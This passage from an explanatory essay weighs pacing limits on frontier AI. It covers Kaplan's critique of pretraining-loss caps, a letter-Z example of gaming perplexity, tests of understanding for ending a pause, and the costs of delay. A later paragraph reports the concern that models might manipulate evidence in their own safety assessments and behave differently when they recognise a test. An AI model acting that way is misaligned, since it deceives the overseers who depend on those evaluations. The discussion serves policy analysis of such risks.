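Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's own scale of overall ability, OpenAI's models compare as follows:

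| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. The second drawback is that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and the model with a perplexity of 10 gives each of those words a probability of one in a billion. Its average loss rises by about 0.09 and its perplexity to about 11, but it is hardly less useful. They still think the limit would be better than nothing and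 harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit rose. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research.

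These measures could help decide when to stop, but most of them describe what models can do rather than how well people understand them. Deciding when to restart requires a test of understanding, and the companies have not agreed on one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people oversee AI agents, which is closer to such a test. In a more direct test, researchers would inspect a new model's workings, predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tried, and then try those situations. Arup did something similar when it calculated how much damping the Millennium Bridge needed and then sent 2,000 people across.

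AI models might interfere with assessments of their own safety, which bridges and aircraft could not do. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may do much of the research behind future risk assessments, and that they might manipulate the evidence. Unlike the steel at Milford Haven, a model might also behave differently when it is being tested, so any test for ending an AI pause would have to work even on a model that can recognise it as a test.

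### What people would give up

A company that pauses alone mainly loses ground to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all paused together, they would largely keep their positions, and more of the burden would fall on people waiting for what better models might do.

The harm from delaying AI's benefits could be very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a six-month pause might delay some cures by about six months. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the pause.

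Such losses are hard to count even afterwards. In its list, AI Impacts attributes between 100,000 and a million deaths to not running challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, but in its summary of the same case it gives the figure as many thousands. Estimates for AI are far less certain, because they depend on cures nobody has found and on a disaster that has not happened. Whether a pause would be worthwhile depends mainly on how likely that disaster is and how much developers could learn during the pause. The two sides disagree most on these two points.
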